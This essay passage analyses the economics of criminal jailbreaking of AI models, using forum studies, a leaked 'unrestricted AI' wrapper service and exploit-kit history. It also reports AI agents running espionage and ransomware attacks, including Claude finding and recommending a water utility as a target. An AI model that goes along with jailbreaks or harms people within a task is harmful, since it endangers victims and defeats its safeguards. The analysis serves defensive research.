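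Open models appeal most to people who worry about being watched. A jailbreak may get a model to answer, but the provider still receives the question. For someone planning a serious crime, keeping that question private could matter more than getting a better answer. They can get that privacy by running an open model on their own computer, but generally not by renting one from an anonymous seller.

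The biggest advantage of closed models is that the best ones are more capable than open models. How much this matters depends on how far behind the open models are and what the offender wants to do.

### What the capability gap is worth

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University estimated in December 2026 that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months. The estimate may not apply to other uses. It also probably reflects performance on tests more than in real crimes, since real attacks involve accounts, targets and money as well as technical skill.

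By this estimate, jailbreaking a leading closed model gives an offender a head start of 5 to 13 months. A scammer whose emails will work just as well next year gains little from that. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in popular software could gain a lot, because defenders with access to the best closed models may find and fix the flaw before an open model can find it.

A simple calculation shows how the size of the gap affects the value of a jailbreak. Suppose a successful use of the best closed model is worth $v$ to an offender, and that this value doubles each year as models improve. An open model that trails by $\ell$ months is then worth $v \times 2^{-\ell/12}$. If the jailbreak costs $C$ per use and reduces the quality of the output by a fraction $t$, the gain from using it instead of the open model is

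$$v\left(1 - t - 2^{-\ell/12}\right) - C$$

The table uses $v$ = $10 and the $1.27 cost of a shared jailbreak from the earlier example, and a running cost of zero for the open model. Zhu and colleagues measured the quality losses for a strong and a weak Claude model, but a loss in test accuracy may not reduce an output's value by the same proportion.

| How far the open model trails | No quality loss | 7.7% loss | 33.1% loss |
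|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | −$1.27 | −$2.04 | −$4.58 |
| 5 months | $1.24 | $0.47 | −$2.07 |
| 13 months | $4.01 | $3.24 | $0.70 |

A jailbreak that causes no loss of quality is worthwhile only if the gap is at least about 2.4 months. That minimum rises to about 4 months with a 7.7% loss and about 10.6 months with a 33.1% loss. At the lower end of the Russian estimate, an offender with a good jailbreak would therefore still have a reason to use it, but one with a crude jailbreak would do better with an open model. Privacy and freedom from bans would make the open model more attractive, while the cost of hardware would make it less so.

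This result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of a model's output doubles every year. If it doubled every six months, a 5-month gap would make the closed model's output worth 78% more than the open model's, rather than 33% more. Jailbreaks for closed models could therefore become more valuable even if open models stayed the same number of months behind.

For many tasks, the value of a jailbreak also doesn't rise smoothly with the capability gap between closed and open models. If both models can write a usable phishing email, jailbreaking the closed one adds almost nothing for that purpose, however large the gap. If only the closed model can complete an attack with many steps, an offender might pay a large part of the attack's value for a jailbreak. That premium would disappear quite suddenly once an open model could complete the attack too.

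We should therefore expect demand for jailbreaks to rise when a company releases a much better closed model and fall as open models catch up. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, provides some evidence for the rise. It describes people on underground forums discussing alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around their release on 9 June. But hobbyists and criminals discuss every major release, and people who discuss jailbreaks won't necessarily buy them. Records of what people paid for jailbreaks before and after such releases would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published any.

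Only Anthropic's trusted partners could use Mythos 5, so a jailbreak for it would have been useless to almost everyone on the forum unless they could get a partner's login.

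## Do the paid services work, and have they made crime easier?

Most chatbots marketed to criminals seem to have been poor products, at least until the end of 2025. AI could still have made crime easier, because offenders can misuse an ordinary model without buying anything on a forum. People who doubt that much has changed rely mainly on what offenders write to one another, while those who think crime has become easier point to attacks that AI companies and security firms have investigated.

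The two sides often measure different things. Forum posts show that people discuss these services and payments show that people buy them, but neither shows that customers used them successfully. Even a customer who succeeds may do no more harm than they would have done with older tools. To know whether crime has become easier, we need some idea of uplift, which is how much more an offender can do with a new tool than with the tools they already had.

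### What forum users say about criminal chatbots

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 threads closely, and one author read more than 20,000 further discussions.

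Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in jailbroken chatbots but very little sign that anyone was using them successfully. Many posts asked for free access. Others speculated about how AI would change hacking, or showed off chatbot answers about illegal activity, which were usually very general. People who had tried to get working code out of these products often reported that it took a lot of expert help. They saw no significant evidence that novices had learned hacking from the services or built working tools with them. When the apparent developers of one well-known product closed it, they wrote that customers could have got the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

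Novices mostly preferred ready-made scripts, which other forum members sell, or give away once the scripts become less effective. This fits the earlier cost model, since a novice's best alternative to a jailbreak is often a finished program that someone else has tested. Hughes and colleagues also argue that many newcomers want company and a place in the community, which a chatbot doesn't offer, as much as they want technical knowledge.

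More skilled members did find AI useful, mainly for looking up errors and writing routine code faster. Much of this work was for their legitimate jobs or hobbies and needed no jailbreak.

The evidence on jailbroken services is weaker than the number of threads makes it look. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to select 2,603 of the 3,203 threads, asking it to pick out discussions of coding and hacking with AI. The other 600 came from random samples, half of them stratified by topic. The researchers warn that the model's selection would have been misleading on its own. Even WormGPT never came up in as many as 25 threads at any one time.

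Successful users may also have kept quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the services worked well, they would expect to see guides, spin-off products and sellers boasting about results. This argument relies on an absence of evidence, but it is fairly good because the same forums contain plenty of practical discussion about schemes in which AI does help. Members compared notes on filling websites with generated text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and carrying out romance scams, even though they too had competitors and reasons for secrecy.

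### Jailbreaks that last a week

Hughes and colleagues report that forum members had early success jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but frustration became widespread after late 2024. Members found it increasingly hard to get a working jailbreak, which usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many thought DeepSeek's models were less strictly guarded than American ones, which is consistent with FAR.AI's tests. Others shared jailbreaks for open-weight models that they ran on their own computers, but these models were slower and much less useful.

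Hughes and colleagues conclude that even safeguards that are fairly easy to get around hold novices back, because they add work. The earlier cost model left out the time people spend looking for a jailbreak to copy. Suppose the search takes an hour, worth $20, and the person then uses the jailbreak once a day. If the jailbreak lasts six months, the search adds about 11 cents per use. If it lasts five days, the search adds $4 per use, more than three times the $1.27 that each use of a shared jailbreak cost in the original example.

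These lifetimes come from users' accounts, not from tests, and a jailbreak that no longer works for a novice may still work for someone who can alter it. The frustration also seems to have begun before Anthropic introduced its strong classifiers in 2025, so better refusal training and quicker patching more likely explain at least the start of it. Still, Hughes and colleagues are critical of the AI industry and acknowledge that their support for safeguards may seem odd in a critical paper. That makes the finding somewhat more credible than if a provider had reported it.

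Hughes and colleagues saw less discussion of criminal chatbots from early 2024 onward, even though short-lived jailbreaks should have made customers more interested in services that repair them. Customers may have stopped believing the sellers, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the trade may have moved to Telegram and Discord.

### Doubts among experienced offenders

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they may have missed the most capable criminals. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) partly fills this gap, because its sources included Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers kept 163 of the 12,707 threads that a search tool returned for January to July 2025. These threads came from 21 forums and contained messages from 1,661 people. The researchers judged about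 32% of the conversations to be technically expert.

They labelled what people were discussing and counted how often each label came up. These were some of the most common.

| Subject | Share of all labels |
|---|---|
| Particular criminal AI tools and how well they perform | 16.4% |
| Getting around the safeguards of mainstream models | 12.8% |
| How best to use mainstream models for crime | 8.8% |
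| Doubts about what AI can really do | 8.8% |
| Complaints that AI is lowering the quality of forum posts | 4.8% |
| Fears about being identified | 3.2% |

The participants discussed 27 criminal AI products, but 21 came up only once or twice. Some couldn't tell whether a product they had read about in the news existed. Experienced members dismissed several products as jailbroken ordinary models, and one buyer worried that a seller could use a hidden back door to take whatever the customer stole. Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, and that many of the dedicated tools were of little value or outright scams.

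Paquette works for Flare Systems, the security company that supplied the data. Flare sells information about online threats, so it would benefit commercially from making criminal AI look more dangerous, but the study's conclusion goes against that interest. The forum members have interests too. Someone who sells handwritten malware has good reason to call AI-written code rubbish, and one sceptic admitted that he might be trying to protect his job. Undercover analysts, who have to keep up a conversation to remain on the forums, probably wrote some of the posts.

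### Inside a leaked service

Forum posts contain opinions about the services, but a leak of one service's source code let researchers check what it did. This was the Mistral-based service mentioned earlier, with about 200 paying customers among more than 4,000 registered users. Коммерсантъ reports that Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that the code instructed the model to play an AI without restrictions. The service's advertised abilities to scan networks automatically and generate viruses that change their own code were invented, and it actually retold public articles about cybersecurity.

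So at most 5% of registered users had paid. The researchers found similar services charging $60 to $700. If each of the 200 customers made one payment in that range, the operator took in between $12,000 and $140,000 for a product that offered almost nothing beyond a free model and a search engine.

Many users may have registered out of curiosity, so the low share who paid doesn't prove that people recognized the product as fake. One leaked service is also too little evidence to judge how common such fakes are, and an operator careless enough to let the source code leak may have been worse than most. But the case shows that a seller could attract about 200 paying customers with invented features.

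### Why bad services can drive out good ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about quality. His example was used cars, and Americans call a bad one a lemon. A buyer who can't tell good cars from lemons will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and, in turn, the price.

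Suppose a working criminal chatbot is worth $V$ a month to a customer, a fake is worth nothing, and a share $\theta$ of the services on sale work. A customer who can't tell which ones work will pay at most $\theta V$. If it costs $K$ a month per customer to run a working service, honest sellers can stay in business only if

$$\theta V \geq K$$

With $V$ = $100 and $K$ = $40, honest sellers can survive while at least 40% of the services work. If half work, a customer will pay up to $50. If the share falls to 30%, a customer will pay only $30, and honest sellers lose $10 a month on each customer. As honest sellers leave, the share falls further, until only fakes remain. A fake costs very little to run, so its seller can make money at almost any price.

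Herley and Florêncio applied this reasoning to online crime in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They studied chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and bank logins. Buyers couldn't check the goods or take a cheat to court, and cheats were common. They also asked why anyone who could empty a bank account would sell the login for a tiny fraction of the balance. Presumably most sellers couldn't get the money out, or the goods were worth far less than the sellers claimed.

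The same question applies, with less force, to someone who rents out a supposedly powerful hacking AI for a few dollars a month. A thief who sells a bank login gives up some of its value, but the owner of a jailbreak can keep using it while renting it out. The owner still loses something if the extra use leads the provider to patch the jailbreak sooner.

Free trials and monthly billing help buyers only partly. A trial shows a customer whether the chatbot refuses a request, but a novice can't easily judge whether its code works or its advice is sound. The leaked service might have passed a trial, since Mistral's model writes fluently about security. Customers skilled enough to detect a fake generally need the product less.

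If this explanation is right, trade should do better where buyers can check the goods immediately, and the two forum studies found roughly that. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts for ordinary chatbots, where a login either works or doesn't. In one post collected by Dupont and colleagues, a seller asked $80 for a Google account whose subscription normally cost $250 a month. Hughes and colleagues also found people selling fake nude images of real women for about $1 each, a paid service that evidently worked and did serious harm. Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of such images from their sample because they seemed peripheral to the spread of AI among cybercriminals. Judging "criminal AI" only by hacking and fraud therefore leaves out one of the clearest examples of a working product.

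Another solution is to trade only with people who have something to lose. One buyer in the Dupont study offered $120 an hour for help setting up a private model, with the money held in escrow by a third party until both sides were satisfied. Herley and Florêncio expected the more capable criminals to avoid the open market and deal with partners they trusted. This is a problem for the sceptics, because the theory that best explains the bad products on open forums also predicts that good ones would be sold elsewhere. Dupont and colleagues studied vetted forums, which partly addresses the problem, but members may keep the most valuable knowledge private even there.

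### Attacks with real victims

Reports of actual operations can cover offenders who never post on a forum. The most important case is the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to IPA (2026), a Japanese government agency that summarised the report, AI agents carried out most of the campaign on their own. A study of the market for criminal chatbots would have missed the campaign because the attackers used Claude directly.

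Forum researchers take the case seriously, with reservations. Dupont and colleagues praise Anthropic's analysis as thorough but note that Claude's false statements hampered the attackers. Hughes and colleagues point out that Claude mainly coordinated common hacking tools rather than inventing new ones, and they cite a critic who argued that many of the attempts had failed. But a high failure rate matters less to an attacker when each attempt is cheap, and getting into even a few of about thirty targets could be an excellent return for an intelligence service.

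Two cases from 2026 concern people who may have lacked the skills for what they attempted. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker who had no background in industrial control systems but used Claude in a broad search for targets. Claude found the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, without being asked to look for it, identified the utility as critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. Claude had given the attacker a target they hadn't thought of, but the attack still failed.

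The other case is a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, in which the attacker's AI agent rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), a specialist at Sysdig, which uncovered the attack, says that somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. An analyst at another security company said that the victim's data couldn't be recovered and that the AI might have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom. If so, the victim had no reason to pay, and the attacker may have had no way to collect the money. AI can therefore make an attack more harmful without making it profitable, which would matter most with careless or vindictive offenders.

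Positive Technologies and ITMO collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. In five of them, models acted autonomously or almost so. That count overstates autonomous crime because it includes lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which agents escaped from a controlled environment.

Someone detected each of these cases and chose to publish it. AI companies can see prompts that forum researchers can't, but only those sent to their own models, and they generally don't release the data. They also have mixed incentives, because reporting a disrupted attack makes their investigators look competent and their models look powerful, but also reveals that the safeguards failed. Security firms have a simpler incentive, since frightened companies buy more protection. None of this makes the cases false, but we can't use them to calculate how often offenders succeed, because we don't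 know how many other attempts failed or succeeded unnoticed.

### What a rise in talk can mean

Security firms also count forum discussions, and the best-known counts come from KELA, which monitors cybercrime forums. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* reports KELA's findings that discussion of jailbreaking rose 52% in 2024 and mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics rose 219%. KELA also found that demand for these tools was strong enough that sellers were cheating other criminals with fake versions.

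The second figure seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who saw discussion of criminal chatbots decline from early 2024. The two studies cover different forums and count different things, but both could be right even about the same forum. Sellers launched most of the early products in the summer of 2023, so a count for that year includes many months when there was almost nothing to mention. If people had begun discussing the tools in September 2023 and continued at a constant rate, the 2024 total would have been three times the 2023 total, a 200% rise with no month-to-month growth.

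A rise in mentions also doesn't show what people were saying, since a request for free access, a complaint about a scam and a report of success each count as one mention. A decline is hard to interpret too. Hughes and colleagues took a decline in discussion of automated article writing as a sign of success, because people had less to ask once their methods worked, but they took a decline in talk about criminal chatbots as a sign of disappointment. Both readings are reasonable, but they depend on having read the posts, where Hughes and colleagues found reports of success with article writing and hardly any with the chatbots.

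In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggested that a more useful count might be the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. Sellers have little reason to hide such a claim, so researchers could track it over time. He added that sellers who advertise AI don't necessarily use it. A seller may add "AI" to an old product's description to attract customers, as legitimate companies do.

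### From use to harm

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked at where in the process of fraud people talk about AI. They studied almost 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments made up to January 2026 on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They sorted nine communities by the stage of fraud each dealt with, from hacking and stolen card data to forged documents, attacks on banks and money laundering. Talk about AI was common in the communities where people learn and share techniques, but the later stages remained "largely untouched".

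This fits Florêncio and Herley's argument that the hard part of many frauds is getting the money out. If AI mostly helps with preparation, then making preparation easier will increase successful fraud only until offenders reach the next obstacle, such as a bank's checks or a shortage of people willing to launder money. However, the evidence only covers what people talk about. The communities for banks and laundering together had under 5% of the posts, and people who make a living from those stages may have the most reason to be discreet.

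The available figures for harm aren't specific to jailbreaks. Sundriyal and colleagues cite the FBI, which received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. That total equals about 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2024. The true figure could be much higher, since many victims won't know that a scammer used AI, or lower, since some may blame AI for an ordinary scam. An unknown part of the loss also has nothing to do with jailbreaking, because fraudsters can clone a voice or translate a message with legal tools that never refuse.

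Uplift is only the part of these losses that wouldn't have happened without AI. If the same fraudsters would have stolen 90% of the money anyway, the uplift would be about $89 million, and if they would have stolen half, it would be about $447 million. Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that scams using AI are larger and more profitable. This is closer to a measure of uplift, but scammers who were already more successful may be the ones who can afford new tools. A better test would follow the same groups before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar groups that didn't.

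On the evidence up to the end of 2025, the sceptics have the better case about the paid chatbots. Their case about AI and crime in general is weaker, because their data end before the models of 2026 and leave out states, closed groups and anyone who jailbreaks a leading model without discussing it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anybody using a language model to discover a new software flaw, but they acknowledge that a major innovation in 2026 could change the situation. Models have improved quickly since the earliest threads they studied. IPA notes that OpenAI's models went from solving 27% of the tasks in a hacking test to 76% within months in 2025. By December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO found that the best systems were solving more than 90% of the tasks in two popular tests of cyber skills.

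Better models could help experienced offenders without helping novices much, or the reverse. Until 2025, the gains seem to have gone mainly to people who could already spot mistakes in the output. That skill matters less when an agent tests and corrects its own work. The JadePuffer attack suggests that this shift had begun by mid-2026, although the agent still made errors that an experienced criminal would probably have caught. Dupont expects fraud to benefit sooner than malware, partly because organisations increasingly have AI systems defending them while most individuals don't. He calls this assessment "very uncertain".

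## What does the history of exploit kits suggest?

Exploit kits were software packages that infected website visitors' computers through known flaws in their browsers. By 2012, a customer could rent one for a few hundred dollars, with technical support included. Paid jailbreaking is still young and hard to observe, but the trade in exploit kits has already risen and declined. Its history can help us judge when commoditisation lets unskilled people commit a crime and when it only makes one step of the crime cheaper.

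### How breaking into browsers became a service

A typical victim opened an ordinary website that an attacker had tampered with. The site redirected the victim's browser through several other addresses to a server running the kit. The kit checked what software the victim had, chose a suitable exploit and, if the exploit worked, installed the customer's malware. Security researchers call this a drive-by download.

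*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traces exploit kits back to at least 2006. Developers at first sold them like ordinary software, for a one-time fee. Blackhole, the leading kit of 2012, offered a rented server instead. Its developer handled hosting, web addresses and updates, and the customer supplied only the victims and the malware. According to Malwarebytes' *Tools of the Trade*, most kits had a simple web page where customers could log in and see their victims, so people with limited computer skills could use them.

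The trade depended on several kinds of specialists. People who found software flaws wrote the exploits, and kit authors bundled and maintained them. Traffic sellers supplied visitors, often from hacked websites. Malware owners made money from the infected computers, for example by stealing bank logins or selling fake antivirus software. Some middlemen combined the first three jobs, so a customer could hand over malware and pay for each computer it infected.

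| Product | Date | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix kit, licence for one web address | November 2009 | $400 | Grier and colleagues |
| Phoenix kit, later versions | by 2012 | from $2,200 | Grier and colleagues |
| Blackhole, rented server | 2012 | $50 for an hour to $500 for a month | Grier and colleagues |
| Web traffic, as paid to website owners | 2012 | $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits | Grier and colleagues |

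Grier and colleagues couldn't explain why a month of Blackhole cost only ten times as much as an hour. The hourly price may have been a daily price that was mislabeled.

These prices let us estimate what it cost to infect a computer. If a customer pays rent $R$ for a month, buys $V$ visits at $w$ dollars per thousand, and infects a share $s$ of the visitors, each infected computer costs

$$\frac{R}{Vs} + \frac{w}{1000\,s}$$

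Screenshots of Blackhole's own statistics showed success rates of 9% to 14%. If a customer paid $500 in rent and bought 100,000 visits at $3 per thousand, and 10% of the visits succeeded, each infected computer would cost 8 cents, including 5 cents of rent. A customer who bought only 5,000 visits would pay about $1.03 for each. The true costs were probably somewhat higher, because $3 is what a middleman paid for traffic rather than what customers were charged, but a novice could still break into a computer for a few dollars at most.

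### What the authors and their customers earned

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, who used the name Paunch, in October 2013. Group-IB, a Russian security company that worked on the case, said he had more than 1,000 customers and earned about $50,000 a month. If 1,000 customers had each paid $500 every month, the kit would have brought in $500,000 a month, so most presumably rented it only occasionally or had stopped by then. His reported income was still about three times the $16,000 a month that Lin and colleagues traced to WormGPT when its publicity peaked.

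He put some of the money back into the business. KrebsOnSecurity's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that he was buying custom exploits for a second kit, Cool, which was much more expensive and available to far fewer people. He therefore sold a cheap kit widely and kept the newest exploits for customers who could pay more.

Renting out exploit kits was probably a much smaller business than exploiting the victims. Researchers at Cisco estimated in 2015 that ransomware delivered through Angler, the leading kit after Blackhole, brought in about $60 million a year for the criminals who used the kit. The figure is rough because they extrapolated from part of Angler's network. There seems to be no equally good figure for what Angler's developers charged, but $60 million is 100 times the $600,000 a year that Group-IB's estimate implies for Blackhole's author. The gap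 would still be large if the estimate for Angler were several times too high.

### How far a few kits spread

Grier and colleagues had unusually good data on who used the kits. Google gave them 77,353 web addresses that had led browsers to attacks in spring 2012, and the malware from those attacks. They added malware from a public list of sites running Blackhole and Phoenix, which brought the total to more than 10,000 distinct files. They ran the malware on isolated computers, used software to group files that behaved alike, and had analysts identify the groups.

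Blackhole was behind about 28% of the websites that led to an attack, and Incognito, the next most popular kit, was behind 10%. According to the paper's summary, nine kits accounted for 92% of the malicious addresses, but that figure seems to include links that led straight to a malware file, which the researchers couldn't attribute to any kit. The identified kits accounted for roughly half of the websites.

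Drive-by downloads delivered 32 families of malware, including many of the most prominent at the time. Blackhole delivered more families than any other kit, as we would expect of a product with many unrelated customers. In contrast, 92% of Incognito's attack sites installed the same program for stealing information. A kit could therefore be on sale to anybody and still serve mainly one customer or group.

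Grier and colleagues estimated that the attack sites were active for a median of only 2.5 hours, based on records of internet address lookups, mostly from one American provider. Google's browser warnings directly covered just 22% of the sites, generally the longer-lived ones, and typically took 17 hours to flag each of those. Many of the hacked websites that sent visitors to the attack sites, however, stayed in use for weeks.

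Customers who rented the Blackhole exploit kit didn't care that an attack site lasted only hours, because the kit's author replaced it as part of the service. Similarly, a jailbreak that lasts a week or an account that lasts a day is a problem for the customer only if the seller can't replace it cheaply.

### Did lower prices lead to more attacks?

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) provides the best evidence on this question. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian cybercrime forum, which he calls RuMarket. He then collected every identifiable exploit on sale there between July 2010 and April 2017, except those from sellers whom the forum had banned or members had reported as cheats. He found 89 exploits in 38 packages.

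| Type of package | Number | Median price | Price range | Median number of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, rented for about two to three weeks | 6 | $400 | $150 to $2,000 | 7 |
| Standalone exploit, bought outright | 26 | $3,000 | $100 to $8,000 | 1 |
| Malware with a built-in exploit | 6 | $1,250 | $420 to $4,000 | 1 |

Seven standalone exploits at the median price would have cost $21,000, about 52 times the median kit rental. Kit authors may have paid less, because they often used older exploits, but the comparison shows how sharing lowered the cost for each customer. A larger $N$ in the formula for jailbreaks has the same effect.

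The rental price of kits also fell by about 24% a year, according to Allodi's regression, while malware packages became more expensive. He interprets this as a sign that break-ins were becoming a consumer service. That is plausible, but he estimated the kit trend from only five kits after removing an outlier. Kits might also have become cheaper because they worked on fewer computers.

To connect prices with attacks, Allodi checked which exploits Symantec had detected in widespread use. Of the 78 he included, all on sale for at least a year, Symantec had detected 66. After he controlled for the severity of the flaw and the number of replies to the advertisement, a package that cost twice as much had about half the odds of widespread use. For an exploit with the average chance of 85%, that would mean a fall to about 73%.

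This is only a correlation, but it supports the idea that price is a barrier. Only 12 of the exploits never came into widespread use, so a few unusual cases could have affected the result. Sellers may also charge more for exploits meant for careful, selective attacks, which Symantec's data would mostly miss. In that case, the buyer's purpose would explain both the high price and the limited use.

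Allodi's forum also avoided some of the problems that sellers of criminal chatbots face. It punished cheats, and most sellers used an escrow service. Sellers could also identify a flaw by its number in a public catalogue, so buyers could look up which software the exploit attacked and how serious the flaw was without seeing the exploit itself. This partly solves Arrow's information paradox. In a small sample of advertisements, five of the nine that gave catalogue numbers showed signs of a sale, compared with one of the five that didn't describe the flaw at all. Jailbreaks have no such catalogue, so when a seller claims that one works on a particular model, the buyer has no independent record to check the claim against.

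### What criminals still couldn't buy

If every step of a crime were for sale, someone with money but no skill could assemble a whole criminal business. People have called this a "cybercrime IKEA", according to TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf*. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied eight anonymous online markets from 2011 to 2017, starting with Silk Road and ending with AlphaBay, to find out how close the underground had come to this.

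The researchers began with a theory of when a business buys something and when it makes it. Commodities are interchangeable, so a buyer can easily switch sellers and doesn't need a relationship with any of them. Anonymous markets suit such goods. Something tailored to one buyer requires trust and negotiation, so criminals are more likely to make it themselves or get it from a partner.

Van Wegberg and colleagues listed the components that common criminal businesses need, from malware and web hosting to getting the money out. They labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a program to sort about 44,000. To estimate sales, they multiplied each listing's price by its number of customer reviews. This estimate is conservative because not every customer leaves a review.

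| What was for sale | Estimated revenue, 2011 to 2017 |
|---|---|
| Getting money out, mainly stolen card details | $7,864,318 |
| Websites and related services | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam | $97,280 |
| Malware | $57,598 |
| Exploits | $17,603 |
| Guides and tutorials, sold to individuals | $2,620,635 |

Card details and similar goods made up about 93% of the revenue from components that criminals might use in a business. All the other components together earned about $610,000 in six years. Individuals spent more than four times that amount on guides, which suggests that many customers wanted to learn how to commit a crime, or at least read about it, and that far fewer bought these components. The researchers found no listings for three components, including customer support for victims of extortion.

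Van Wegberg and colleagues conclude that commoditisation was patchier than people had assumed. They note that ransomware reportedly earned more than $1 billion in 2016. If anyone could buy the components of such a profitable business, we would expect many newcomers to enter and component sales to rise sharply. Sales grew, but far more slowly than that, so some essential part was probably still hard to buy.

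This is a good argument, but the data leave out much of the trade. The researchers acknowledge that anonymous markets are unsuitable for subscriptions and for offers in other languages, which would exclude most rented exploit kits as well as today's wrapper services. The $17,603 for exploits mainly reflects cheap goods, because sellers of valuable exploits had better places to sell them. *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) describes forums as another important channel for suppliers. The finding that some components were missing from these markets is therefore more reliable than the low revenue figures.

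These studies suggest that cheap exploit kits removed the skill barrier to infecting computers but not the barriers to making money from infected computers. Kits changed crime as much as they did partly because there was already a market for infected computers. A kit customer who didn't know how to steal from a computer's owner could sell control of the computer to someone who did.

### Why the kits declined

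Arrests are the most obvious explanation, since the two leading kits disappeared after police action. Blackhole faded after its author's arrest in 2013. Angler vanished in June 2016, within days of the announcement that Russian police had arrested members of a gang called Lurk. Kaspersky, a security company that helped with the investigation, later said the same gang was behind Angler.

The arrests probably explain why these particular kits ended, but they don't explain the decline of the whole trade well. The trade survived the arrest of its leading author in 2013, and Angler took Blackhole's place. Allodi mentions that RuMarket tightened its admission rules after Russian authorities in 2013 arrested a prominent member, who may well have been Paunch. The forum later relaxed the rules, and about three new exploit sellers continued to appear each year. Grier and colleagues warned in 2012 that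 other kits could replace any one that disappeared.

There is better evidence that making targets harder to attack hurt exploit kits. The number of new Java exploits on RuMarket fell sharply after 2013. An update in January 2013 had strengthened Java's default security settings, and major browsers later began blocking Java content unless the user allowed it. No one tested the cause with an experiment, but the fall was specific to Java. New exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software kept appearing at a steady rate, and an arrest or a general loss of interest would probably have reduced those too.

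Kit authors had another target, however, in Adobe Flash. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) describes Flash, then on more than a billion devices, as the software that kits attacked most often, and lists flaws from that year that Angler and other kits were already using. Browsers began blocking Flash by default soon afterward, and Adobe ended support for it in 2020. This time kit authors had no equally common and vulnerable plugin to switch to, which is probably why no new kit became as important as Angler, although a few smaller ones survived.

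Automatic browser updates probably mattered too, because they reduced the number of people running old versions. In the earlier example, if updates cut the share of visitors that a kit could infect from 10% to 1%, the cost per infected computer would rise from 8 cents to 80 cents, with rent and traffic prices unchanged. But automatic updates spread gradually over the same years in which Java and Flash declined, so their effects are very hard to separate. Criminals were also finding other ways into computers, such as email attachments and stolen passwords, and may have abandoned kits partly because those methods worked better.

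I think the loss of vulnerable plugins was the most important cause of exploit kits' decline, and the evidence for this is good but indirect. Automatic updates probably contributed too. Arrests mostly changed who led the market and when.

### Six stages of a criminal innovation

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, propose thinking of cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. As Hughes and colleagues summarise the framework, a new kind of crime needs certain preconditions, and offenders must then overcome barriers to entry. They compete to find a way to scale up, and run into bottlenecks. Growth also depends on defenders being absent or ineffective. Eventually the crime reaches saturation, when competition or a shortage of resources stops its growth.

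The table applies these stages to exploit kits and to jailbreaking for crime.

| Stage | Exploit kits | Jailbreaking for crime |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Millions of browsers with known flaws | Capable models that anyone can use but that refuse some requests |
| Barriers to entry | Writing exploits, until authors rented out kits | Finding a jailbreak that works and keeping an account |
| Ways to scale up | Rented servers and purchased traffic | Copied jailbreaks, wrapper services and agents |
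| Bottlenecks | Fresh exploits and ways to make money from victims | Short-lived jailbreaks, dishonest sellers and the later steps of the crime |
| Weak defences | Owners who updated late, and attack sites that moved within hours | Providers with poor safeguards, and accounts in other people's names |
| Saturation | Rival kits and a shrinking number of vulnerable browsers | Free open-weight models and few customers willing to pay |

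Jailbreaking for crime seems to have got past the barriers to entry, at least for weakly guarded models, and sellers have tried several ways to scale up. Forum evidence up to the end of 2025 suggests that most of them then got stuck at the bottlenecks. Agents may offer another route, because they can carry out some of the later steps that a chatbot leaves to the customer. Cheap text generation may already be close to saturation, since so many free models can do it.

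According to a summary of the framework on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, criminals can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so they have to pay for new products out of profits. Blackhole's author could afford to buy exploits because he already had a successful business. A chatbot seller with a few dozen customers would find it much harder to pay for a week of expert work on a new jailbreak, which may help explain why so many sellers rely on free ones.

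The framework is better for organising evidence than for making predictions. It doesn't specify how high a barrier has to be to stop a crime from spreading, and almost any history can fit its six stages in hindsight. An activity can also be at several stages at once, as jailbreaking is.

### Where the comparison holds

Exploits and jailbreaks are both hard to find but easy to copy, which favours renting them to many people over using them alone. Sellers in both trades moved from selling a product to selling a maintained service, largely because the product kept breaking.

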